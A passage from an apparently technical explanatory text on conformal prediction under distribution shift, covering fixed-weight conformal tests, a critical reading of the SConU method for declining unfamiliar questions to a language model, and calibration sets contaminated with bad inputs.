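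The theorem also holds with the distances computed from the scores instead of the inputs. Changes in vocabulary that don't affect the scores then add no penalty, although the bank would have to estimate the distances from data. For a merged test, the bank can use the fused score, so adding more scores does not multiply the penalty.

Fixed weights need no likelihood ratio and preserve the exact guarantee if the data are exchangeable. Weights that vary with the input don't preserve it, because they are correct only for the shift they describe. But fixed weights protect only against changes that are small among the heavily weighted inputs, so they would not help if the app's traffic doubled overnight. In an experiment on Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a substantial period, while coverage with fixed weights stayed approximately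 on target.

### SConU: declining questions that look unfamiliar

Weights and separate calibration adapt the test to the shift, whereas *SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal p-values to exclude questions that do not fit the calibration set. It first tests whether the language model is unusually uncertain about a question. If the question is not excluded, the system returns a list of answers that should contain the correct one with probability at least 1 − α.

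The uncertainty score is the entropy of the model's answers. The first p-value is the ordinary conformal p-value for this score. The second p-value counts a calibration question only if its entropy is at least as high as the new question's and its answer list, calibrated on the other questions, contains the correct answer. The system declines a question if the p-value is below a limit δ, set equal to α.

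The cross-subject tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on exam questions from MMLU-Pro. With calibration on psychology questions and α = 0.28, the answer lists missed the correct answer most often in mathematics, for 83% of questions. After filtering with the first p-value, the miss rate in mathematics fell to 15%, and the other subjects stayed within the 28% limit. Some other pairs of calibration and test subjects still slightly exceeded the limit, but Wang and colleagues report that the second p-value brought all of them within it.

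These results are less reassuring than they look, because the 83% refers to all mathematics questions and the 15% only to those that passed the filter, which are usually easier because the filter removes uncertain questions. A limit of δ = 0.28 is also very high for a significance test, since the test can decline 28% of questions even when the subject has not changed.

Filtering only the new questions also weakens the original guarantee. Without any shift, the lists miss the correct answer for at most 28% of questions, and the filter may remove 28% of questions. If every miss passed the filter, the miss rate among the remaining questions could reach 0.28/0.72 = 39%. In practice the rate will probably fall, because uncertain questions tend to be harder, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Without a shift, the bank could restore the guarantee by choosing an entropy cutoff on separate data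 and applying it to both calibration and new questions. This would not be enough under a shift, because when a model repeats the same wrong answer to a mathematics question, the entropy is low and the question passes the filter.

The second p-value counts only some of the calibration questions that the first one counts, so it is never larger, and a test that uses it declines at least as many questions. Wang and colleagues' proof of its validity assumes that the smaller count satisfies the same probability bound as the full count, but a smaller count makes low p-values more likely. Suppose the lists miss the correct answer for 28% of calibration questions. If these questions are spread evenly over all levels of entropy, a test with δ = 0.28 declines about 39% of questions from the same source. If they are the 28% with the highest entropy, it declines 56%.

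Wang and colleagues also report violations within a single subject, where the calibration and test sets are random halves of the same question set and so are exchangeable. For Qwen-2-7B on health questions, the miss rate averaged 10.19% over 100 random splits, against a target of 10%. The standard deviation across splits was 2.85 percentage points, so the average has a standard error of about 0.3 points, and the excess of 0.19 points is within sampling error.

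An appendix proposes computing several uncertainty measures for each input, applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to their p-values, and declining to answer if it rejects any null hypothesis. Without a correction for dependence, this is the same as running the Simes test on each input. Combining measures would help catch questions that have normal entropy but look unusual on another measure, but it would not restore the guarantee for the remaining questions.

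### Bad inputs in the calibration set

Even if the traffic never changes, some bad messages may have slipped into the calibration set. As noted for hallucination labels, this usually makes the test too cautious. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* gives the exact condition. For a test at level α, contamination lowers the bound on the false-rejection rate if, on average, more than a share α of the bad calibration inputs score above the rejection threshold. Any useful detector should meet this condition at α = 5%.

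Deleting the most suspicious calibration messages without checking them, in order to regain the lost power, can invalidate the test because the remaining messages may understate how often good messages look suspicious. If all 1,000 calibration messages are good and the bank removes the 20 most suspicious, a nominal 5% test rejects about 6.9% of good messages and a nominal 1% test rejects about 2.9%.

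Label-Trim, the paper's remedy, has a person check the highest-scoring calibration inputs, for example the top 50, and removes only those confirmed as bad. This keeps the false-rejection rate approximately under control. In the experiments, power increased most when the target rate was low and the calibration set contained few bad inputs. A bank with a fused score would check the 50 highest-ranked messages. If it merges separate p-values, it has to check the top messages on each score, which could take up to 150 labels for three scores.
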